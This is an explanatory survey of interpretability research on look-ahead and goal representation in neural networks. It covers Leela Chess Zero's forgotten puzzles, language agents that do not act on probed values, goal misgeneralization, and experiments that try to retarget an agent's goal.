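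Transformers pass information between squares through attention heads. Each head calculates a weight for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, which sets how much one square receives from the other. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Setting the weight for that pair of squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights. A probe could also predict the best third move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

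Search requires comparing several lines of play, rather than following only one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence of comparison in 609 puzzles where Leela gave about half its probability to each of two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other. Cruz also found effects from disrupting the fifth move and weaker effects from disrupting the seventh.

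Some of this machinery seems to depend on how a line ends. The layer-12 head mattered more when the line led to checkmate, and another head in that layer mattered more when it did not. Cruz says the experiments cannot settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. For example, probes could detect the opponent's replies in the activations, but patching the squares involved had no clear effect on the move chosen. The layer-12 head also still carried information along the winning line in some puzzles where Leela preferred a different first move.

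### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) studied such failures systematically in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. To see which move the network would choose if its computation stopped early, they adapted the logit lens, which switches off everything the later layers would add and passes the result to the policy head. This gives a full set of move probabilities at every layer. When they entered each layer's choices in a tournament, layer 10 was rated 1082, layer 13 (the next to last, since they number layers from 0) was rated 1670, and the full network was rated 2268.

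In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at some earlier layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and they collected 8,648 of them using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required the full network to give more than 50% to each of the player's later moves once the correct earlier moves had been played, so the network could finish the win if the first move was played for it.

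In one forgotten puzzle, Black wins by giving up a rook on g4:

| Move | Layer 10 | Layer 13 | Output | Estimated chance of winning after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes g4 (the sacrifice) | 88.0% | 61.0% | 12.1% | 97.9% |
| Rook to f1, with check | 2.0% | 16.9% | 40.4% | 0.8% |
| Rook to h1 | 0.9% | 5.0% | 23.0% | 0.9% |

The last column comes from the network's own value head. Most forgotten puzzles are of this kind. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network replaces the winning move with a quiet one. Nearly half end in checkmate.

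The last layer adds about 600 Elo points to the network's strength, so whatever makes the layer reject these sacrifices must usually help or at least do little damage.

### Did look-ahead find the winning moves?

A winning move can rank first at a middle layer without any look-ahead. The middle layers play badly and tend to favour aggressive moves. In the forgotten puzzles, 77.9% of the winning moves are captures and 76.9% give check. A network that simply ranked captures and checks highly would put many of these moves first by chance.

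To test for look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found similar patterns. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect. In 61.6% of puzzles, the single weight in the layer-12 head mattered more than the other 4,095 combined. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. By the researchers' main measure, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they used for patching.

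Look-ahead could be present without being the reason the winning move ranked first. To test this, the researchers took puzzles where look-ahead was present and the winning move still led at layer 13, and cut the weight that carries information back from the third move. The winning move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 5.8% when they instead cut the most active other weight in the same head. When they also cut a second look-ahead weight, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control.

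These are lower bounds, because the same information can reach the first move's square by other paths. They are good evidence that look-ahead found the winning move in a substantial share of forgotten puzzles. In the others, an early preference for aggressive moves may have been enough to favor the winning move.

### A late preference for safety

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the network mainly overrides it in the feed-forward step that follows. Because that step processes each square's activations separately, the network is probably reweighing information it already has rather than finding a better line of play.

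To describe what changes, Sandmann and colleagues used terms from Stockfish 8's hand-designed scoring function. One term measures king safety, for example, and another measures threats. If layer $\ell$ gives move $m$ the probability $\pi_\ell(m)$, and the move changes term $c$ by $\Delta c_m$, the layer's preference for that term is

$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m.$$

Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 0.4 and a quiet move raises it by 0.2. A layer that gives the sacrifice a probability of 70% and the quiet move 30% has a preference for king safety of −0.22, the average change weighted by those probabilities. If a later layer gives them 20% and 80%, its preference is 0.08. Across 10,000 positions from ordinary games, the late layers showed a growing preference for moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats, and a falling preference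 for attacking moves.

The researchers then tried to reverse this shift. For each term, they found the direction in activation space that most increases the network's preference for it, averaged over ordinary positions, and added or subtracted a multiple of that direction on every square. The best setting reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats at layer 13. It raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to about 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. The network also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that the researchers had not used to choose the setting. Random directions helped much less.

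The experiment supports the idea that a preference for safety causes much of the forgetting. But with steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering did more than recover answers the network had already found. Puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks, so making the network bolder should help even on puzzles where it had not found the answer. Sandmann and colleagues do not know how the network implements its preference for safety.

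### The value head sees the position after the move

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the winning move above the position after the network's own choice. The researchers got these ratings by playing each move on the board and running the network again, which is a step of search outside the network, much like the code that scores every legal move for Ruoss and colleagues' chess program. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that the network had already computed the higher rating for the winning move when it chose a different one.

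At the puzzle position itself, the value head also misses the win, giving on average a 21.6% chance of winning, 42.1% of drawing and 36.3% of losing. After the winning move, its estimate of the chance of winning rises to 75.6%. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that there is "no same-input contradiction between the two heads".

They also checked whether the two heads were consistent. The value of a position $s$ should equal the average value of the positions $s_m$ that its moves lead to, weighted by how likely the policy is to play them:

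$$V(s)=\sum_m \pi(m\mid s)\,V(s_m).$$

For the chance of winning a forgotten puzzle, the right-hand side averages 23.0%, close to the value head's 21.6%. The winning move contributes 12.8 percentage points, more than half of the total, because the policy gives it 16.9% and the chance of winning after it is 75.7%. This check does not penalise a policy for being confident, unlike the KL divergence between heads that Grupen and colleagues measured.

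Despite the close match, the value head's estimate is wrong. Leela's value head learned from the results of games played with a tree search, which would almost always find the winning move, so an accurate estimate would be much nearer to 75%. The value head shares the policy head's mistake, as we would expect if the override happens in the trunk, before either head reads the result. Applying the value head to middle layers would test this more directly, because its estimate should be higher there if the trunk briefly represents the position as winning.

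### Training would have favoured the winning move

Leela's policy head is trained to match the results of a search, not to solve puzzles. To check whether this could explain the forgetting, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produced Leela's training data on each forgotten puzzle. On average, it put 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to prefer the winning move.

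The full engine recovers most forgotten puzzles with enough search. The researchers also tested a version of the engine that took its move probabilities from layer 13. The table gives the share of puzzles in which each version played the winning move, by the number of positions it could search.

| Puzzles | Source of move probabilities | 1 | 8 | 32 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Output | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 97.8% |
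| Forgotten | Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 98.6% |
| Solved | Output | 100% | 99.98% | Over 99.99% | 100% |
| Solved | Layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.97% |

The researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the output was right, so the output scores 0% and 100% in the first column. The later columns are more informative because they show how much a misleading policy head delays the search.

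At least two things therefore influence Leela's choice of move, and they can conflict. One is where a line of play leads, and the other is how safe a move looks. Both favour some moves over others, so both are part of evaluation. The preference for safety probably developed because safe moves usually win more games, and it carries over to positions where they don't.

### Language agents that pass over better actions

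In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in language models that act as agents. They tested Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B with about 20 billion. In the first task, the agent walks to a goal on a 5-by-5 grid with obstacles. It can see only the neighbouring squares, but the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. In the second task, WebShop, the agent searches and clicks through a simulated online shop to buy a product that fits an instruction. It receives a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how well the product fits.

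The agents often moved back and forth between the same squares. Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether the agents lacked the information they needed or had it but didn't use it. They trained linear probes to read the values of the available actions from the model's activations before it wrote anything.

They first had to decide what counted as value. In the grid, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ was

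$$V(s,a)=-d(s_a,g),$$

where $d(s_a,g)$ is the length of the shortest known path from the resulting square $s_a$ to the goal $g$, treating unseen squares as open. In the shop, they made the model click on a product and let it continue by itself 40 times, then averaged the final rewards. The table shows how often the model's choice and the probe were right.

| Task | Model | Both right | Only the choice right | Only the probe right | Both wrong |
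|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 39.6% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 64.0% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| Shop | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 40.4% | 8.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
| Shop | GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| Shop | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 40.4% | 9.5% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

In the grid, the probes were right in at least about 98% of states, while the best model chose correctly in 64%. The probes also did well where an obstacle forced a detour, so they were not just detecting the straight-line direction of the goal.

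The shop results are less precise because each product's average comes from only 40 attempts. If the final rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two products' averages has a standard error of about 0.09. Some products labelled "better" are probably no better. But random errors in the labels should make both the probe and the model look worse, so they don't easily explain why the probe did so much better than the model.

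### Reading a value and changing a choice

A probe can read a quantity from a direction that the network barely uses, as in Saha and colleagues' motion and colour networks. Suppose one neuron's activation is the value $v$ of an action, and another's is $v+k$, where $k$ is something irrelevant. The policy depends only on the second neuron. A probe trained to find $v$ will rely on the first, because $k$ doesn't affect it. Adding 1 to the first neuron will raise the probe's reading by 1 without affecting the choice. But when the value itself rises by 1, both activations rise by 1, and an experimenter who reproduces this by adding 1 to both will change the choice.

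Luo and colleagues compared these two kinds of edit. One pushed the activations along the direction that the probe reads. The other, which they call Natural Value Transport, used changes that normally accompany a change in value. For the grid, they gave the model pairs of prompts that were identical except that one square was blocked in the first and free in the second. They recorded the change in the probe's readings, $\Delta v$, and the change in the activations, $\Delta h$, and fitted a matrix $B$ so that

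$$\Delta h\approx B\,\Delta v.$$

To favour an action, they added $B$ times the desired change in value to the activations. For the shop, they fitted $B$ to differences between the activations for two products on the same page.

Pushing along the probe's direction by the amount its readings implied had little effect on the models' choices. Larger pushes worked in some layers, but not consistently. Natural Value Transport shifted the choice more reliably, mainly in later layers, while random edits of the same size did not.

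The successful edit may change more than value. Marking a square as blocked changes how the model represents the map as well as its distances to the goal. An edit learned from such pairs might work by making a square look blocked, and an agent can avoid walls without estimating any values. In the shop, products that earn high rewards may share features, such as matching the requested colour, so the edit might just make one product look like a closer match.

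Luo and colleagues also let the probe pick the best action at each step and used the edit to push the model towards it. Across 100 maps, success in the grid rose from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for the larger Qwen model. Rewards in the shop also rose for all three, and the largest gain was from 0.358 to 0.452. Some of the improvement in the grid may have come from a separate step, in which the researchers replaced any move into a known obstacle or off the map with the probe's best valid move.

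### How much of a plan can a probe read?

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also studied GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They used larger grids, from 7 to 15 squares wide, and showed the agent the whole map. They trained a small neural network to decode the map from the agent's activations, and it got roughly 70% to 75% of the squares right. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map.

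Many of the agent's mistakes could therefore be sensible moves based on an inaccurate map. In that case, the planning would work but the information supplied to it would be wrong, which is nearly the reverse of Luo and colleagues' explanation. Both explanations could be true, since the smaller grids are easier to represent and Luo and colleagues' prompts list the known squares explicitly. Some agreement with the decoded map is due to chance, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal.

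The design of a probe can affect what researchers conclude about a network. Arghal and colleagues found that a linear probe decoded only 39.1% of squares correctly, and took this as a sign that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. Luo and colleagues' linear probes decoded 96% of squares for the same model, though on smaller grids. Arghal and colleagues gave their probe the activations $h$ and the coordinates $x$ and $y$ of a square. For each possible content of the square, such as a wall or the goal, a linear probe of this kind calculates

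$$\text{score}=w\cdot h+ux+vy+b.$$

The activations add the same amount to the score at every square, so the probe can't use them to locate the goal. The probe's low score is therefore weak evidence that the encoding is nonlinear. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting separate outputs for each square.

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten actions. Using activations from after the model wrote out its reasoning, the decoder predicted the next action correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% using activations from before the reasoning. Longer plans were much harder to decode. The best decoder, which used activations from before the reasoning, got the first five actions all correct in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed in 0.1% of cases, but this is a weak baseline because a decoder using only the rough direction of the goal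 would also beat it.

The decoder was trained on the actions the agent took, so it can reveal only the route the agent is about to follow. Search would also involve routes the agent considered and rejected. Cruz's puzzles with two good moves provide some evidence of such alternatives in Leela, but this decoder cannot provide such evidence for a language model.

The decoded information was also hard to change. Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from runs where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This affected the agent's actions only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the tokens that describe the grid or the token just before the action. Patching single layers where they had trained their probes had no effect. In Leela, by contrast, changing one attention weight sometimes changed the move.

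### Does the gap imply a separate planner?

If a network computes the right answer and then chooses something else, the computation and the choice are at least partly separate. Imagine a chess network that adds 2 to a move's score if look-ahead finds a forced checkmate after it, and subtracts 3 if the move gives up a piece. A sacrifice that forces checkmate scores −1 and a quiet move scores 0, so the network plays the quiet move. If an experimenter removes the penalty, the network plays the sacrifice. This does not mean that the look-ahead would work for a different goal.

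This network would forget puzzles much as Leela does, and steering against its preference for safety would recover the solutions. But its look-ahead can only find checkmates, so an engineer who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible would have no general planner to redirect toward that goal.

Leela's look-ahead is broader, because it also handles lines that win material. Still, some heads respond differently to checkmate, which suggests that some of the look-ahead has adapted to particular ways of winning. The steering experiments changed how Leela balanced safety against attack, but both normally serve winning, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether its look-ahead could serve another goal.

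It is also unclear whether the quantity decoded from the language models is a value. Luo and colleagues could decode every grid square's distance to the goal, even for squares the agent could not reach in one move. The model might use these distances to rank its actions, or it might represent them as facts about the map without using them to choose an action.

To show that such a quantity acts as a value, an experimenter would need to raise it for one action without changing the model's representation of the map, and find that the model becomes more likely to take that action. The same should hold for other actions and in other states. Luo and colleagues' edits raise the model's preference for many different actions, but they do not hold the map fixed.

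The edits make the agents more successful, but that doesn't show whether the distances already influenced the model's choices. If the model computes values in order to choose and then fails to act on them, the edits strengthen an existing link between the values and its choices. If the distances never influenced its choices, the probe and the edits together create a new link, and the agent could improve just as much.

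## Can the goal be changed while the planning stays intact?

If a network's search and evaluation are separate, an engineer should be able to replace its goal and still get good plans. This is the most direct test of separation. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes finding a network's search and pointing it at a new goal, which would work only if the network passes this test. To pass, the agent would have to pursue the new goal about as well as the old one, because a planner with outdated heuristics may still reach the new goal, but slowly.

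An agent's behaviour can change without its goal changing. Bush and colleagues made the Sokoban agent take a longer route, but it was still pushing boxes to targets, so they had changed only its plan. Every Sokoban level has the same goal, and *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* calls retargeting infeasible in that environment. The evidence on changing goals therefore comes from other agents.

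### Agents that keep their skills and lose their goal

Some agents' goals seem to change without any editing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still dodged and jumped well but mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues something other than what training rewarded.

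In another game, agents earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Arghal and colleagues found that a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs on a grid with no door. When a key lay on one of two equally short paths, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs.

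The behavior of such an agent doesn't show that it has separate parts for skill and for the goal, with only the goal part at fault, because a much simpler design would behave the same way. Imagine two programs that play CoinRun. One stores "the right-hand end of the level" as its goal and plans a route there. The other has two rules, which are to run right and to jump if something is in the way. Both avoid obstacles and ignore a coin in the middle of the level. An engineer could send the first program to the coin by changing the stored goal, but would have to write new rules for the second.

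Langosco and colleagues' formal definition can't distinguish these programs either, because it considers only the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. It starts with the probability of that path under a mixture of goal-seeking agents,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $R$ is a possible reward function and $\eta(R)$ is its prior probability. It then compares this with the path's probability under a mixture of policies that have no goal. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old position had a probability of over 99.9% of coming from a goal-seeking agent. A path that got stuck after the starting point moved had a probability of about 7%. The calculation tells purposeful paths from aimless ones, but the two CoinRun programs take the same path. Langosco and colleagues say themselves that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

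They also found that the agent's actor and critic had learned different things. The critic gave much higher values near the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. To test whether the actor followed the same values, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor that followed it would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to positions next to the wall, while the actor had learned only to move right. As with the Sokoban network's value head, replacing the critic would not redirect the trained agent.

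Further training is the ordinary way to give an agent a new goal, but it may not remove the old one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Twelve agents learned to seek one object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 then learned to seek a second. Brown and Young tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and fitted a score to each object, so that

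$$P(\text{A over B})=\sigma(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. For pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7% of cases. These agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they had never seen together.

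However, features of the first object kept some of their value after the second stage of training, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, agents also learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. So retraining mostly added to the old goal and adjusted it. An agent with consistent scores may not store its preferences apart from its navigation, because reflexes that attract it to particular shapes and colours could produce the same scores.

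### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

Researchers have to edit the network to learn more. The best-known attempt used one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters that controls a mouse in a maze. The mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which in training was always within the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes found it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

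Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied 5,239 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which improved the prediction even when the number of steps was included. A planner that minimized the time to reach the cheese would use only the number of steps, since cheese just across a wall may be a long walk away. The mouse seems to respond partly to how close the cheese looks.

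About halfway through the network, one layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 map of activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active at the position of the cheese. When they replaced these channels' activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

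Next, the researchers set a single activation in one of these channels to 5.5, at a position of their choosing, and left the other 32,767 activations in the layer alone. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and calculated the typical probability of each correct step on the way to the chosen square:

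$$P_{\text{path}}=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}.$$

Here $t$ is the length of the shortest path and $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of the path's next step. On 13 by 13 mazes, the metric averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

These numbers don't measure how often the mouse arrives. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow the path without a mistake only 1.3% of the time, but it may arrive much more often because it can recover from a wrong step.

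The edits made the mouse more likely to reach a chosen square, wherever it was, but they worked less well in large mazes and for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

The edits may also have left the goal unchanged. An active spot in a cheese channel seems to mark the cheese's location for the rest of the network, so moving the spot resembles moving the cheese. Another experiment supports this reading. Mini and colleagues calculated how the layer's activations change when cheese is present, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, often as if the cheese were hidden. Adding it had no effect, though we would expect it to strengthen the attraction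 if the vector controlled how much the mouse wanted cheese. The vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

The network has an editable input for the location of its target. This is a real form of separation, because the mouse keeps some of its ability to find its way when the target changes. But the input can only specify a place, so an engineer could not use it to make the mouse avoid cheese or visit two places in order. It is also unclear whether the network searches. These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path to any square and the mouse never has to compare two routes to the same place.

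### Retargeting attempts in 2026

More recent attempts have used language models and robots. Arghal and colleagues ran a patching experiment with GPT-OSS-20B on pairs of grids that shared no optimal first move, so a patch that redirected the agent would have to change its move.

Two groups worked with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In *STAGE* (2026), an added adapter steered a simulated robot towards a different object than it would otherwise have picked up. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) describes editing the model's own activations with steering vectors taken from runs on its normal tasks.

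*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the separation into the agent. One network turns the goal into a direction, which the policy receives as an input. The researchers trained such policies to drive a robot through a U-shaped maze and to push a puck, then reversed the direction without retraining.

| Agent | What the researchers changed | Result |
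|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B on a grid | Activations in one layer | Move changed in 0 of 456 runs |
| GPT-OSS-20B on a grid | Activations in all layers | Move changed every time |
| Robot with an adapter | Its movements, towards a new object | Lifted the object in 3 of 3 cases, finished the task in 0 of 3 |
| Robot with edited activations | One set of steering vectors | No run reached the other goal |
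| Maze robot with a direction input | Direction reversed | Success at the original goal fell from 45.8% to 0.2% |
| Puck pusher with a direction input | Direction reversed | Success at the original goal fell from 35.9% to 2.9% |

None of these results shows an agent pursuing a new goal as competently as it pursued its old one. The language model's perfect score is the least informative, because copying every layer's activations for the grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and copying every layer's activations just before the move mostly copies the answer. Copying activations one layer at a time failed, which suggests that no single layer the researchers tried holds the goal in a form that controls the choice.

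The robot with the adapter could reach and lift the new object, but it never completed the full task of picking it up and putting it in place. The adapter also acted on the robot's movements, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model contains a goal that could be exchanged.

The other robot model had trained on ten instructions, none of which contained a negation. When the researchers negated an instruction in 92 matched cases, the robot became only 5 percentage points less likely to carry out the task, and the margin of error included no change. The model may use an instruction to select a learned routine rather than to work out what to achieve.

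The puck pusher comes closest to a clean result. After the reversal it still touched the puck often but rarely moved it to the original goal, so its skill at making contact seems to have survived the change. However, failing at the old goal doesn't show that it succeeded at a new one, and the engineers had given the policy a separate goal input from the start.

An engineer can also edit weights. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports that small groups of parameters determine which rewards a simple agent maximises, and that fine-tuning restricted to a few parameters can find these groups. This is some evidence that the goal is stored compactly. But fine-tuning rewards the agent for doing well at the new task, so it could improve the agent's skills at that task as well as change its goal.

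### Scoring stored plans with a new goal

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that separates goals from plans exactly. It describes each step an agent takes by a list of features $\phi$, such as the food and water the agent finds there. The goal is a list of weights $w$, where each weight is how much one feature is worth, so the reward for a step is $\phi\cdot w$.

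Suppose the agent always follows the same policy $\pi$. Its value for an action $a$ in state $s$ is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. The weights are the same at every step, so we can take them out of the sum:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{i\ge 0}\gamma^i\,\phi_{t+1+i}\Big]\cdot w=\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w.$$

The expected future features $\psi^\pi$ are called successor features. They depend on the environment and the policy, but not on the goal. If the goal changes, the agent can calculate the new value of its old policy with one multiplication per feature.

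Imagine an animal that knows a northern route with plenty of food and a southern route with plenty of water. A middle route has a good amount of both, but the animal has never learned it.

| Route | $\psi$ (food, water) | Value for $w=(1,0)$ | Value for $w=(0,1)$ | Value for $w=(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, stored | (1, 0.2) | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| South, stored | (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
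| Middle, not stored | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

When the animal is only hungry or only thirsty, rescoring its stored routes finds the best one. When it wants food and water equally, it takes the north route, worth 1.2, and misses the middle route, worth 1.6. Its evaluation is correct for both stored routes, but those routes reflect its earlier goals. If the weights on food and water add up to 1, a stored route is best only when the weight on food is at least 75% or at most 22%.

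Barreto and colleagues partly get around this by letting the agent combine its stored policies as it goes. In every state, it takes the action that looks best under any of them:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\ \max_i\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w.$$

If the successor features are accurate, the resulting policy is provably at least as good as every stored policy. It can be better, because the animal can start on one route and switch to another. But the animal only considers options that consist of a single step followed by an old policy. If one step towards the middle route, followed by the old northern policy, leads back north for a total of (0.9, 0.2), the animal values that step at 1.1 and goes north as before.

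A second theorem limits how much the agent can lose. If it has stored the best policies for goals $w_j$ and now has the goal $w$, then with accurate successor features

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max}\,\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert,$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of any step's feature list. For the animal, the goal (1, 1) is at a distance of 1 from both old goals. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\phi_{\max}$ is 0.12, the loss can be at most 2.4. The actual loss is 0.4, so the bound is loose, but it does show that an agent can rely on old plans only when the new goal is close to an old one. A later paper from Barreto's group, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019), extends the guarantees to goals that no weighting of the features can express exactly.

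The method worked well in two tests. In a four-room world where the value of three kinds of object changed 250 times, agents with successor features earned more than twice as much reward as agents that reused old policies in another way. In the second test, a simulated arm trained on four targets also got better at reaching eight others. However, the features in that test were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already supplied the terms needed to state the new goals. A network in ordinary training would have to discover those terms.

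Even here, the parts are not fully independent. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that successor features depend on the policy under which the agent learned them. If a new goal requires a new policy, the agent needs new successor features too.

### Models that keep only what the old goals need

An agent with a model of its environment could work out the middle route instead of relying on stored ones. But a learned model can also reflect old goals. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a model used only to calculate values doesn't have to predict everything correctly. The calculation for a policy $\pi$ and a value function $v$ is

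$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\,],$$

where the policy picks the action $a$ and $s'$ is the next state. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same result for every policy and value function in a chosen set.

For example, suppose a door leads to room X or room Y with equal probability, and the agent's goal makes both rooms worth 5. A model that always predicts room X gives the correct average value of 5. If a new goal makes X worth 10 and Y worth 0, the true average is still 5, but the model predicts 10. A planner using this model would make bad decisions even if the new value function were perfect.

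Adding policies and value functions to the set rules out more of these faulty models. If the environment has $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, and the set contains $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent value functions, then the models that remain form a space of dimension at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S|\,|A|-mk\big).$$

With 10 states, 4 actions and 4 policies, the limit is 200 for five value functions and 0 for ten, which leaves only the true model. An agent with a single goal may need to evaluate only a few value functions, so its trained model can be wrong about anything they don't depend on.

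Grimm and colleagues count MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that plans with a learned model, as an example of this principle. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents leaving out irrelevant detail as an advantage because it reserves a model's limited capacity for the task. But leaving out detail is a risk for someone who wants to change the goal. Although engineers wrote MuZero's tree search as separate code, its model may lack information that a different goal would require.

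### What an agent with many goals must learn

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result in the other direction. They consider an agent that takes a goal as an input, where a goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They show that anyone who can observe this agent's choices can recover the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

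$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.37 for goals with 5 subgoals and 0.11 for goals with 51.

In the proof, we give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. To find out how often a button opens a door, for example, we ask the agent to make the door open either at most twice in ten presses or at least three times. Its first action reveals which option it is pursuing. Then we move the dividing line between the options. If the agent changes its choice when they become "at most once" and "at least twice", the button probably works about 20% of the time.

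The theorem requires competence at every goal up to a certain length, but in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues also recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory to agents that can't see their whole environment. However, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals all concern the result of its next action, it can be optimal even though nothing about the environment's transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

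This gives some support to the idea that training on many goals leads to general knowledge, which a planner could use for new goals. But the theorem is about what an observer can learn from an agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't show how the agent uses that information, for planning or anything else. For example, if Shannon's dictionary of chess moves had a separate list of moves for every possible goal, an observer could recover the rules of chess from it, even though it contains no search or evaluation.

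### Which training conditions favour separation?

These results suggest that a quantity becomes replaceable when it varies during training and the agent has to respond to it. The maze network was trained with cheese in many positions, so it learned to take the position as an input. Those positions were all near the top-right corner, and the edits worked best near the path to that corner. The reward was always for cheese, and nobody has found an input that makes the network seek anything else.

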